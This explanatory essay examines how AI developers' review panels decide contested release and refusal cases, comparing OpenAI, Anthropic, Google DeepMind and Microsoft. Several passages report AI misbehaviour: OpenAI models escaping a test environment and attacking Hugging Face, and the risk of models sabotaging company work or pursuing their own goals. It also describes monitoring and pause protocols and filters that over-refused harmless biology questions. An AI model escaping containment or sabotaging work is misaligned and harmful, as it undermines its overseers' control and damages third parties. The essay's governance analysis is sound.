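# How review panels decide contested AI release and refusal cases

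## What review panels decide and what makes a case hard

Companies that build advanced AI models write rules about what a model may do and when the public may use it. When those rules don't cover a case, developers often hand it to a review panel, which may include staff, outsiders or both. Panels make or recommend two kinds of decision. A release decision determines whether, when and to whom a company makes a model available, either for use inside the company or for sale to the public. A refusal decision determines which requests a model should decline, answer in part, or answer only for approved users.

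In November 2026, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were divided over a release question. Both companies had models far stronger than any they had put on sale. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely. One proposal was to reserve the strongest models for internal use. Some insiders thought the control problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. An Anthropic spokesperson answered that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, since the company's responsibility starts in training and covers how its own staff use the model. Because the sources are anonymous, the article is better evidence that the disagreement exists than of how many people were on each side.

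The refusal question arose in May 2026, when an automated filter blocked a request for Claude, Anthropic's model, to help with a grant application. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the applicants wanted to study changes that would make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause months of pain and fever, spread more easily and escape immunity. Such gain-of-function research may help people design vaccines and treatments, but it may also produce a more dangerous virus. The application described the researchers as civilians, but the work was to take place at a military institute.

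When Anthropic published this case and four similar ones in September, experts disagreed about them. Wain-Hobson, a long-standing critic of such experiments and not a neutral source, collected their reactions from the press in *Anthropic Park 2*. The virologist Kristian Andersen called the work basic research. Marc Eloit, a virologist retired from the Institut Pasteur, had seen no example of something scientists could not have done without AI, but granted that AI makes the methods accessible to more people. Kevin Esvelt of MIT saw no evidence of an imminent attack but was very worried. Gregory Koblentz, who studies biodefence, thought it impossible to determine whether the research was connected to a state weapons programme. Wain-Hobson was most bothered that none of them mentioned the users' efforts to hide who they were.

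Closing the accounts was an easy decision because the applicants worked in a region where Anthropic does not offer its service, so the company did not have to take a view on virology. The hard question is what Claude should do when a virologist working openly in a permitted country submits the same application.

### How a release differs from a refusal

A release is one large decision that sets the terms for everyone who will use the model, and the company may be unable to reverse it. If the company publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network), anyone can copy them and run the model indefinitely. If it keeps the model on its own servers, it can switch off access. Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone* opens with an example from 2026, when Anthropic switched off access to a model named Fable 5 after the US government ordered it to suspend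 access for foreign nationals. Even after that, rivals can train their own models on answers they have already collected, which developers call distillation. The only misuse of its Fable or Mythos models that Anthropic described in its September report was distillation.

A model may apply a refusal rule to millions of small decisions with no panel present, so a panel that chooses the rule is also choosing an error rate. If a filter wrongly stops one in a hundred harmless biology questions, it will make a hundred thousand mistakes over ten million of them. That many failures would be unacceptable in a release process but may be tolerable for a refusal rule, and the panel can reduce the number. An anonymous biologist, writing as a guest author in Cremieux, complained that Fable 5's first safeguards blocked questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework. Forkast reported that on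 August 7, 2026, Anthropic retrained the filter and cut fallbacks on harmless biology questions by roughly 85 percent. A fallback sends the question to a weaker model, in this case Opus 5, instead of refusing it. Questions on virology, toxicology and drug design continued to go to the weaker model.

Errors in a refusal rule can cause lasting harm, because a panel can correct the rule only for future requests. Anthropic also described a subscriber, probably a consultant to Mali's state intelligence service, who used Claude to build a surveillance platform covering roughly 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the account and added new detection, but the ban had no effect on the platform, which runs on local machines with local models.

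The two kinds of decision also depend on each other. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with tight restrictions on biology because it could no longer rule out that its newest models could give dangerous help. These refusal rules were part of what made the release acceptable.

### From rule to verdict

Most of the terms in this field refer to one of five linked steps: a rule, evidence, safeguards, residual risk and a verdict. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows clearly how the steps connect, though eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was preparing another version.

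The rule is usually a capability threshold, a described level of dangerous ability that triggers stronger safeguards once the company judges that a model has reached it. OpenAI set two thresholds. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with Critical capability could open unprecedented routes. OpenAI tracked these levels in three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself.

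The evidence comes mainly from evaluations, which test what a model can do, and from longer probing by specialists. OpenAI's staff summarise it in a Capabilities Report. A separate Safeguards Report covers the measures that make harm less likely, such as filters, access limits and monitoring of use, and the checks on whether they work. Residual risk is the risk that remains after accounting for these safeguards. A model with alarming abilities but good safeguards may carry less residual risk than a weaker model with poor safeguards.

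OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal panel, then reads both reports, assesses the residual risk and recommends that leadership approve deployment, order further evaluation or require stronger protection. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before a model with High capability is deployed. For Critical capability, they must also do so during development, whether or not the company plans a release.

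A developer may also have to produce a safety case, which uses evidence to argue in writing that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Anthropic (2026) described a similar duty in the public log of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Once a model crossed a certain threshold for automating AI research, the company had to set out the most immediate risks of the model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them. Since February 2026, Anthropic has also published Risk Reports, periodic accounts of its models' risks and its reasons for accepting them.

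The same chain fits the chikungunya application. The rule is Anthropic's ban on helping to develop biological weapons. The evidence is the text of the application and the institution it names, the safeguard is the filter, and the residual risk is whatever dangerous help still gets through. If the filter also stops a vaccine, that loss does not count as residual risk, which covers only harm that a model might contribute to. A panel that follows the chain strictly will therefore leave the loss out. In practice, members consider it when they interpret words like "sufficiently", and they can disagree a good deal about those words without misreading the rule.

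### Where the difficulty comes from

A hard case is one that existing rules do not settle. The rule may be unclear, the evidence may be inconclusive, or two aims may conflict. Identifying the cause is useful because the three causes need very different remedies.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, in force from February 24, 2026, included an unclear threshold for AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities or doubling the productivity of researchers. Researchers may work twice as fast without progress doubling if a shortage of computing power holds them back, so a panel could have agreed on every fact about a model and still disagreed about whether it met the threshold. In version 3.1, on April 2, Anthropic specified the overall rate of progress, which is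 probably the harder standard to meet. It described the change as a clarification that did not significantly alter the policy's substance.

Legal philosophers have argued about such cases for decades. H. L. A. Hart, in *The Concept of Law* (1961), used the phrase "open texture" for the way general words have a core of settled meaning and a margin where competent speakers disagree. A rule against vehicles in a park plainly covers a car, but the word "vehicle" does not settle whether the rule covers a child's electric toy car. Hart traced the problem to two handicaps of anyone who writes rules for the future, "relative ignorance of fact" and "relative indeterminacy of aim". The people who wrote the park rule did not foresee the toy car, so they never decided how much quiet they would give up for children's play. On Hart's account, a judge who meets the toy car has to balance the competing interests,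 and in doing so makes a little new law. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) applies Hart's two handicaps to AI.

Ronald Dworkin rejected this view in his 1975 article "Hard Cases". He thought one side may have a right to win even when no rule settles the matter. The judge has to find out which side does by working out which principles best justify the legislation and the precedents, the past decisions that later judges must follow or explain departing from. Dworkin imagined a judge of superhuman patience, Hercules, who could do this for an entire legal system.

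If Hart is right, a panel deciding a case at the margin of a rule is making policy, and the pressing question is who gave it that authority. If Dworkin is right, the panel must explain how its verdict fits earlier ones and the purposes behind the rule. Company panels seem closer to Hart's picture, because they have few published verdicts to reason from and nobody outside the company ordinarily has a right to a particular outcome. Unlike courts, developers can also rewrite the rule, as Anthropic did within six weeks. This is perhaps too convenient, since the company that writes the threshold also interprets and amends it, and could amend it because a model is about to cross it.

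A case can also be hard because the evidence is inconclusive, even when the rule is clear and everyone knows which fact would settle the matter. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research. It conceded that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and rested on judgments "more subjective than we would like". So it published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, although the threshold did not require one. A year earlier, Anthropic had instead acted as though a model might have crossed the line when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, quote its description of that decision as a "precautionary and provisional action". OpenAI also took the cautious course in August 2026,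 when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical ability in its Astra model. Any threshold needs a rule about which way doubt counts, or the panel will have to decide that case by case.

In refusal cases, the missing fact is often why the person asked. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* noted that Anthropic withheld the scientists' names partly because it was uncertain about their aims. Asking them might not have resolved the doubt, since researchers may not know what their work is for. Anthropic cites the Soviet programme Biopreparat, which employed thousands of researchers on biological weapons, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work.

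Even if a panel knew that the virologist was honest, the laboratory careful and the purpose a vaccine, its members could still disagree, because one might give more weight to faster medicine and another to keeping a dangerous method out of circulation. Further testing will not resolve this conflict of aims. The biologist writing in Cremieux feared that strict limits would hold back new treatments for decades. Anthropic accepts that the same knowledge can serve a vaccine or a weapon, and restricts it anyway. Release decisions involve similar conflicts. When OpenAI held back its model GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, its head of safety systems described a trade-off between keeping the model within its instructions and keeping it from giving up too easily, in a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. OpenAI had also written one such conflict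 into its 2025 framework. If a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI might adjust its own requirements, provided that it publicly acknowledged the change and judged that the change did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm.

A panel that mistakes a conflict of aims for a shortage of evidence will commission more tests and still disagree when the results arrive. Panels also make the opposite mistake, arguing about values when a week of testing would have settled the matter. Some observers doubt that these cases are hard. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, compared GPT-6.1 Astra to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, and found it peculiar that anyone would debate releasing it. The comparison is fair when a company knows that its model fails in this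 way, but it gives less guidance when tests leave that uncertain.

### Why a group decides, and which groups exist

Groups are useful partly because no single person knows enough. To judge whether research belongs to a weapons programme, Koblentz would look at the scientist's publications, the institution and its affiliations, the funding, and other signs that the country has an active programme. A panel deciding on the refusal rule would also need somebody who understands how the filter behaves. Members also share responsibility. A safety lead who has to recommend against a profitable launch is in a stronger position when colleagues have agreed on the record. This matters if executives may choose profits over safety, as several employees told Mills. But each member can rely on the others and examine the case less closely.

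The remaining reason is legitimacy, meaning whether the people affected have grounds to accept the verdict. A company's own panel is weak on this point. In the Science Media Centre responses, Fazl Barez of Oxford welcomed OpenAI's restraint but argued that such choices should not rest solely on a voluntary process inside the company. An academic whom Wain-Hobson quotes had a similar worry about refusals, that a firm like Anthropic can decide a line of research is dangerous and shut it down. Outside scientists would not necessarily do better. Wain-Hobson expects that a panel of academics would disagree so widely that any consensus would come too late.

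Developers use several kinds of review body, often together. Staff panels are closest to the evidence, but their members also have the clearest conflict of interest (a personal or institutional stake that could bias a reviewer's judgment) because the company pays them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes one such panel, SAG, as an internal group of company leaders from different functions. Board committees, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), sit above management. Outside advisers bring knowledge the company lacks and usually leave the decision to the company. Anthropic also has a body of outside trustees, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), with a say in who reviews its reports. External assessors examine the developer's argument and may publish their findings. In *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the evaluation group METR objected that Anthropic's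 February 2026 Risk Report overlooked the possibility that AI research could speed up substantially before it is fully automated.

These arrangements began as voluntary policies, including an early one that Anthropic first released in September 2023. They are now partly governed by law. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the EU AI Act.

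## Choosing the members and settling who has the last word

A company that founds a review panel has to decide who appoints the members and for how long, how many there should be and what they should know, how many must attend, whether their verdict binds the company, and who can reverse it. *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* (2023), by Jonas Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier, groups the options under five questions, about a board's responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision-making and resources, and discusses how each choice affects the board's ability to reduce risk. It does not recommend a single model, which seems right because the choices depend on one another. For example, a binding vote does little to constrain a company if the chief executive can replace the members in the week before a launch.

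These questions are much more settled in medical research. In the United States, most federally funded studies on people need approval from an institutional review board, the American name for a research ethics committee. Under the federal regulation known as the Common Rule, the institution must pick at least five members, including a scientist, a nonscientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. At a full meeting, a majority of members must attend, including at least one nonscientist, and a study passes if most of those present approve it. A member with a conflicting interest may answer questions but may not take part in the review. Officials of the institution may stop a study that the board has approved, but they may not approve one that it has turned down.

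AI developers have written looser rules for themselves, so it helps to know what the details are for. Short terms let a company bring in people who understand the newest models, but they also give members who hope for reappointment a reason not to annoy the person who decides it. A small panel can meet on the night a problem appears, while a larger one can still judge a virology case when one of its virologists is away. Quorum rules become important when a launch is three days away and the company can choose which members to call.

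Disputes over appointments can also end a panel before it decides anything. In March 2019 Google announced an outside council of eight people to advise it on AI ethics. Thousands of employees signed a petition against one of them, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Another member withdrew, and Google dissolved the council little more than a week after announcing it.

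### OpenAI: the panel recommends, leadership decides

An appendix to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 contains the rules for SAG. Leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, appoints the members for one-year terms and may reappoint them. Leadership also appoints the chair, a role that is supposed to rotate. OpenAI asks for "a diversity of perspectives" but sets no minimum size or quorum, and it doesn't require outside members or provide for a vote. The chair makes any final decision that SAG needs, and so can settle the panel's position when members disagree.

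That position then goes to leadership as a recommendation. Leadership makes the final decision, including whether to accept the residual risk, and it can decide without SAG taking part. OpenAI writes that SAG "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". Without this clause, the panel could veto a launch by never finishing its review, a power nobody had granted it. Dangers that develop quickly are hard to use as a justification for the clause, because the framework already has a fast track under which SAG handles reports of them urgently. The clause matters most when the panel wants more time and leadership does not want to wait.

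SAG still has a lot of influence over what leadership sees. It approves the threat models, which describe how a given ability could lead to severe harm. It can call for deeper testing, ask outside experts for an opinion, or conclude that a model has not crossed a threshold and that no further action is needed. It also reviews proposed changes to the framework itself. OpenAI asks it to keep its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still reducing the risk, which is sensible but also biases it toward milder measures. The members also have their careers, and usually shares, at stake. For some outside expertise, OpenAI planned a Frontier Risk Council of experienced cyber defenders and security practitioners, which would also be advisory (Coulton, 2025, in *OpenAI*).

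The board has authority over OpenAI's leadership. Its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course where necessary. The committee began in May 2024 with the chief executive, Sam Altman, among its members. That September, OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that the SSC would become an independent oversight committee chaired by Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, and that the committee, with the full board, could delay a release until safety concerns had been addressed. The attorneys general of California and Delaware secured similar assurances in October 2025, before they let OpenAI restructure its business. The committee now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company.

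The SSC can reverse decisions, which SAG cannot do, but it has less direct access to the evidence. SAG is supposed to review every deployment the framework covers, while the SSC "will be given visibility into processes" and may look at a decision if it chooses. Most of what the SSC knows comes from the management whose decisions it oversees. A reversal is also worth much less after launch than before.

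Because of European law, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also makes the directors of the company's Irish subsidiary responsible for overseeing systemic risk for EU purposes. Major changes to the framework go to them and to the SSC. The framework also covers California's law, under which the state can seek penalties from a large developer that fails to follow its own framework. But for details of who decides on deployment, it refers readers back to the appendix that lets leadership act without SAG, so a launch that bypassed the panel would probably not break the company's published procedure.

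### Whether the 2026 rewrite changed anything

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. On August 18 the company announced that it would revise its framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) linked the revision to the breach and to the finding that Astra might have critical cyber ability. OpenAI's announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), is mostly about isolating, monitoring and aligning models, and includes no change to the powers of SAG, leadership or the board.

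OpenAI kept using the old framework. On September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it designated Astra as its first model at the Critical level, although in the 2025 text it had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. It had also written that development should halt at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. It paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it meant to deploy, kept its largest planned run on hold, and let other work resume as each workload met new security requirements. One could take those requirements to be the missing safeguards standard, or conclude that OpenAI kept developing a Critical model while it was still writing the rules for one.

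OpenAI has not made clear who chose between those readings. Its public account of the August slowdown doesn't include a recommendation from SAG, and neither does CBS News's report of its September decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18, OpenAI described a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before it goes to customers. It wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with SAG and overseen by the SSC. "May" is weaker than the 2025 rule, under which SAG reviews each covered deployment. The word could be loose drafting in a blog post, or it could mean that some determinations no longer reach the panel. Under the published rules, the 2025 powers still stand.

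The staff who supply SAG with evidence have changed more visibly. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* of December 2023, a dedicated Preparedness team did the technical work and reported to SAG. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. TNW repeated the report in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), then added OpenAI's denial the next day and admitted it should have sought comment first. In *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026), ETV Bharat reported receiving the same statement from OpenAI.

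OpenAI and the Financial Times disagree less than the headlines suggest, and whether OpenAI's changes amount to disbanding a team depends on how one defines a team. OpenAI confirmed that it has separate research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, who all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The Financial Times had described senior staff within existing teams taking over biology and cyber, and it did not withdraw its story. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run the Preparedness team since February, moved to work on the implications of self-improving AI.

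The arrangement may help a review panel because analysts who sit beside the engineers learn about problems sooner. TNW notes that a central risk team can become a place where warnings get filed and forgotten. But no single team below SAG now has the whole picture. If biology and cyber reports come from separate groups, SAG's members have to notice for themselves when one group uses a more lenient standard than the other, and as senior people with other jobs, they may not have the time.

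### Anthropic: two people decide, and sometimes two boards

Anthropic has no standing panel like OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG). Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July 2026, staff draft and comment on a Risk Report, the central document in the process. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) then decide whether the case for going ahead is good enough. The company informs its Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) of the decision, and external reviewers also examine some reports.

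On paper the RSO has a veto, which no member of SAG has, because the decision needs the RSO's approval as well as the chief executive's. Much depends on who holds the job. In October 2024 Anthropic gave it to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. A co-founder is hard to bully, but he is also about as invested in the company's success as anyone can be.

When the argument for a decision relies heavily on comparison with the risk that competitors create, the usual approval rule changes, and the Board and the LTBT must both approve. The reason is a change Anthropic made to its policy in February 2026. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing its own models' risk to an acceptable level whatever others did. Anthropic now argues that if careful developers pause while careless ones press on, the world may end up less safe. That may well be true, but it is a convenient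 argument for a company with a model to sell. Before almost every launch, Anthropic could claim that its rivals are already doing the same thing, and its staff cannot test rivals' unreleased models to check. It therefore makes sense to have the argument reviewed by people who did not write it.

OpenAI's clause on rivals attaches conditions to counter the same temptation. Besides the public acknowledgement and the risk test, OpenAI must rigorously confirm the rival's release, keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim. The clause does not require a board vote. I expect Anthropic's approach to work better when the facts about competitors are unclear, and OpenAI's when outsiders can check them.

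The weak point in Anthropic's rule is the word "heavily". Someone has to judge how much a case relies on competitors before the Board and the LTBT get to vote, and presumably the same pair who want the decision approved make that judgment.

When Anthropic introduced the LTBT in September 2023, it described five trustees with no financial stake in the company and the power to choose a growing share of the Board, eventually a majority. It also said that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The trustees can therefore resist managers more easily than they can resist a united group of investors. Anthropic writes in the policy that a different arrangement is probably best, in which third parties govern all the relevant developers and decide whose safety arguments are adequate.

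### Google DeepMind and Microsoft

Most developers with a safety policy promise some form of oversight. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists internal and external accountability among the features the policies share. But the policies differ a lot in how much detail they give about who decides.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework assigns the work to corporate governance bodies, such as the company's own AGI Safety Council and Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. These bodies review and approve the company's plan when a model reaches an early-warning threshold. If a model has reached a critical level of ability, the company may release it to the general public only after the appropriate body finds the safety case adequate. Read literally, this power is binding and goes further than anything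 OpenAI has granted SAG. But the framework leaves out how council members are chosen, which council has the final say, and whether Google's executives can overrule the councils.

Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, also from February 2025, leaves the final decision to the executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, rather than to a separate panel. In their recommendation to the officers, staff must make the case that safeguards have reduced the model to low or medium risk, that its benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that the company can deploy it securely. The officers must also satisfy themselves that staff made a good-faith attempt to find out what the model can do. The company's internal auditors and board oversee the process.

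| Developer and deciding body | Who appoints | Power | Who can reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: SAG | Leadership, for one-year terms | Recommends; leadership may act without it | Leadership, then the board |
| Anthropic: chief executive and RSO | The company; the RSO is an employee | Decide; Board and LTBT must also approve cases that rest heavily on competitors' risk | The Board, through its general authority over management |
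| Google DeepMind: internal councils (2025) | Not specified in the framework | Approve response plans and safety cases before general release | Not specified in the framework |
| Microsoft: executive officers or delegates (2025) | The company | Make the final decision on a staff recommendation | The board, through general oversight |

In all four companies, people inside the company make the first binding decision. Outsiders enter later, mostly as directors or trustees.

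### The Axon drone vote

Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, set up an AI ethics board in 2018 with experts on policing, law, civil liberties and computing. It is one of the best-documented advisory boards in the technology industry. A year later the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed, which suggested at the time that a board with only advisory power could be effective.

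In May 2022 the board voted eight to four against a small trial in which police would use Taser-armed drones only where they might otherwise fire a gun. On June 2, nine days after a gunman killed nineteen children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company would develop Taser drones for use in schools. This plan was much broader than the one the board had rejected, and members had pleaded with the company not to announce it. After a public outcry, Smith paused the project on June 5. The next day nine of the twelve members announced their resignation.

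Only eight members had voted against the trial, so at least one of the nine who resigned had supported it. The nine left as much over how Axon had treated the board as over drones.

The case is mixed evidence against advisory power. The board's vote did not stop the announcement, but the project stopped within days, probably in part because of the board's public opposition, although many other people were objecting at the same time. The members could embarrass the company, but they could use the strongest way of doing so, resigning, only once. Resigning also meant that the most determined critics would not be there to review Axon's next proposal. Members of an internal panel like SAG have even less of this power, since they would have to give up their jobs and might not be free to explain why.

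### Advisory or binding

One argument for keeping panels advisory is speed. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it was releasing better models more often than ever, and a panel that must approve each decision can become a bottleneck. An advisory panel also leaves the chief executive clearly responsible for the decision, whereas a panel with the final say lets the chief executive blame the panel and its members blame one another. A safety panel may also be badly placed to judge the harm a delay does, such as lost revenue or hospitals receiving security tools a month late.

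Speed is the weaker of these arguments. Since August, OpenAI's monitoring system has alerted the safety, security and research teams when it finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If they cannot establish within thirty minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Ordinary staff can therefore stop work faster than executives could meet, and are expected to do so when in doubt. This is workable because a pause is easy to undo. A panel with the power to block can also act quickly if it has a deadline and everyone knows what happens when it expires.

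Accountability is a better argument, but the public can hold a chief executive responsible for overruling a panel only if it knows what the panel recommended. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments. Employees may ask for a summary of SAG's recommendation, with limits for sensitive material, but the company does not promise the public one. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether, or how often, leadership has overruled the panel.

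The main argument for giving panels binding power is commercial pressure. ETV Bharat reported in August that OpenAI was preparing for a stock market listing that could value it at up to a trillion dollars, while Anthropic's revenue was growing faster. An advisory panel can only hope that leadership listens under those conditions. Leadership sometimes has listened. OpenAI slowed its training and then held back GPT-6.1 Astra, although no panel had the power to force it. But those decisions followed a public security failure, and it is harder to know what the company would have done without one.

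Giving a panel binding power shifts the conflict to who gets appointed. An executive who cannot overrule a panel has a strong reason to fill it with agreeable people, and one-year terms set by leadership make that easy. If SAG's verdicts became binding and nothing else changed, the panel might well become less independent than it is now.

The one-way rule from research ethics looks like the best fit for releases that a company cannot take back, such as publishing a model's weights. Under this rule, the panel could block a release, and leadership could still cancel one that the panel had approved. If the panel wrongly blocked a useful model, the delay would do some harm, but it would usually be easier to repair than a mistaken release. Refusal rules need this protection less because a company can loosen or tighten a filter within days. For these, an advisory panel with a quick way to correct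 mistakes would probably be enough, except where a single answer could cause great harm.

Such a veto would require a different way of choosing the members. OpenAI could do this without lengthening reviews by having the SSC appoint SAG's members for terms that outlast any one launch, and by barring leadership from removing them early.

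## Bringing a case to the panel and stating the question

A panel can't veto a release that never reaches it. Suppose one panel stops 90 percent of the dangerous releases it reviews but reviews only half of all dangerous releases, while another stops 60 percent and reviews them all. The first stops 45 percent of dangerous releases overall, and the second stops 60 percent. A company can therefore weaken its oversight by sending the panel fewer cases, even if the panel's powers stay the same. Outsiders will struggle to notice, because a case that nobody referred leaves no verdict to criticise.

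### What brings a case to the panel

Most reviews start with a new model. OpenAI's 2025 framework covers any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks no existing Safeguards Report addresses. Its first example is every frontier model the company plans to offer to the public. Staff are unlikely to miss a public launch, since it needs a name, a price and an announcement. But this trigger depends on what the company calls a new model, and it may come after employees have used the model for months. The framework partly addresses this delay by also covering agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that OpenAI uses only internally, if they substantially advance what such systems can do.

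A jump in capability can start a review earlier. Under Anthropic's policy of October 2024, a model needed a full assessment once it was notably more capable than the last model to have had one. That meant four times the effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, set these thresholds at six times and three months. Numerical thresholds leave less room for argument, although someone still has to estimate how much extra computing power a better training method is equivalent to. OpenAI relies more on judgment for small updates, which it covers only when the gain in capability is "unexpectedly significant". Test results can also start a review by themselves. OpenAI reached its August 2026 conclusion about Astra after only a few days of evaluations, before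 releasing the model.

A change in deployment conditions is the trigger people most easily overlook, because the model stays the same. OpenAI's examples are letting customers fine-tune a model, publishing its weights and adding significant features, if the change means the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply. A filter that justified the original release may be useless once anyone can download the model and remove the filter.

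Staff can catch cases that the written triggers miss. Any OpenAI employee may raise a possible violation of the framework, and the company commits to tracking and investigating it. According to the law firm Mintz (2025), California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) also protects employees from retaliation when they report critical risks or misleading safety claims. This route works only if someone outside the launch team knows about the release and is willing to challenge it.

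Incidents are the last resort for bringing a case to the panel, since by then something has gone wrong. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident. If harm is imminent, they have 24 hours to notify law enforcement. The attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face fell outside the law's disclosure rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, and OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily. A company that convened its panel only after legally reportable incidents would have missed one of the most serious cases of the year.

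### Who decides whether a rule applies

When it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, SAG makes the final decision. This is better than leaving it to the team that wants to launch the model. The US office that oversees research ethics committees similarly recommends that researchers not decide whether their own studies are exempt from review, because of the potential conflict of interest.

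Under this rule, SAG settles "cases of ambiguity", but a product team that thinks its launch plainly falls outside the framework has no reason to ask, so the panel might never learn that a question existed. Two disputes of this kind arose in OpenAI's early partnership with Microsoft. Both concerned the Deployment Safety Board, which the two companies set up jointly to review models before release.

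### GPT-4 in India and GPT-4 Turbo

Before GPT-4's public launch in March 2023, Microsoft tested a version of it on users in India without the joint board's approval. The New Yorker described the episode in April 2026, in a passage that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*. An employee asked Tasha McCauley, then a member of OpenAI's board, whether she knew about "the breach" in India. She did not, although Sam Altman had just spent many hours briefing the directors. Jacob Hilton, an OpenAI researcher at the time, recalled that the breach "was kind of completely ignored".

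Microsoft's account has changed. When Bing's chatbot began behaving strangely in early 2023, the company told Semafor that it had tested a chat feature based on "earlier models" in India from late 2020, without mentioning GPT-4. It later denied to The New York Times that these tests used GPT-4, then confirmed after the New Yorker article that they had, according to the Indian outlet Madhyamam. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. If so, the joint board had no practical way to stop a partner that controlled its own product.

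The test probably did little harm. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, agreed in her testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, but she argued that the precedent mattered, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. I find this persuasive because a review that people can skip when they expect no harm will catch only the dangers they already expect.

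The GPT-4 Turbo dispute is about who said the model was exempt. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman told her the legal team had cleared a new model to bypass the safety board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no" (Dupré, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal had published a similar account in 2025, in which Murati checked with the company's top lawyer and found he had given no such clearance. When Musk's lawyer pressed Altman about such claims, he defended his honesty in general terms, testifying that he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Daily Journal, *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony*, 2026).

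Murati had direct knowledge and spoke under oath, although she now runs a competing company. Even on her account, GPT-4 Turbo may have been safe, or a careful lawyer might have found it exempt. David Schizer, a governance expert whom Musk's lawyer questioned, thought neither possibility mattered. According to Piedmont Exedra, he believed a board cannot accept a chief executive skipping a review and misleading colleagues about it, even if the model turns out to be safe.

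The panel can solve both problems by counting an exemption only when it has issued one in writing, so that nobody has to remember what the lawyers said. OpenAI's directors could have used such a rule in late 2022, when Altman told them the joint board had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, then a director, later learned that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*.

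### GPT-5.3-Codex

In the next dispute the panel did see the case, and the argument was over what the rules required. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as High capability in cybersecurity. For models at that level, the framework lists safeguards against misalignment, where a model causes harm on its own initiative, to be in place before "large-scale internal deployment". The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI appeared not to have put them in place. Since SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, the group argued that OpenAI had also broken the law (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

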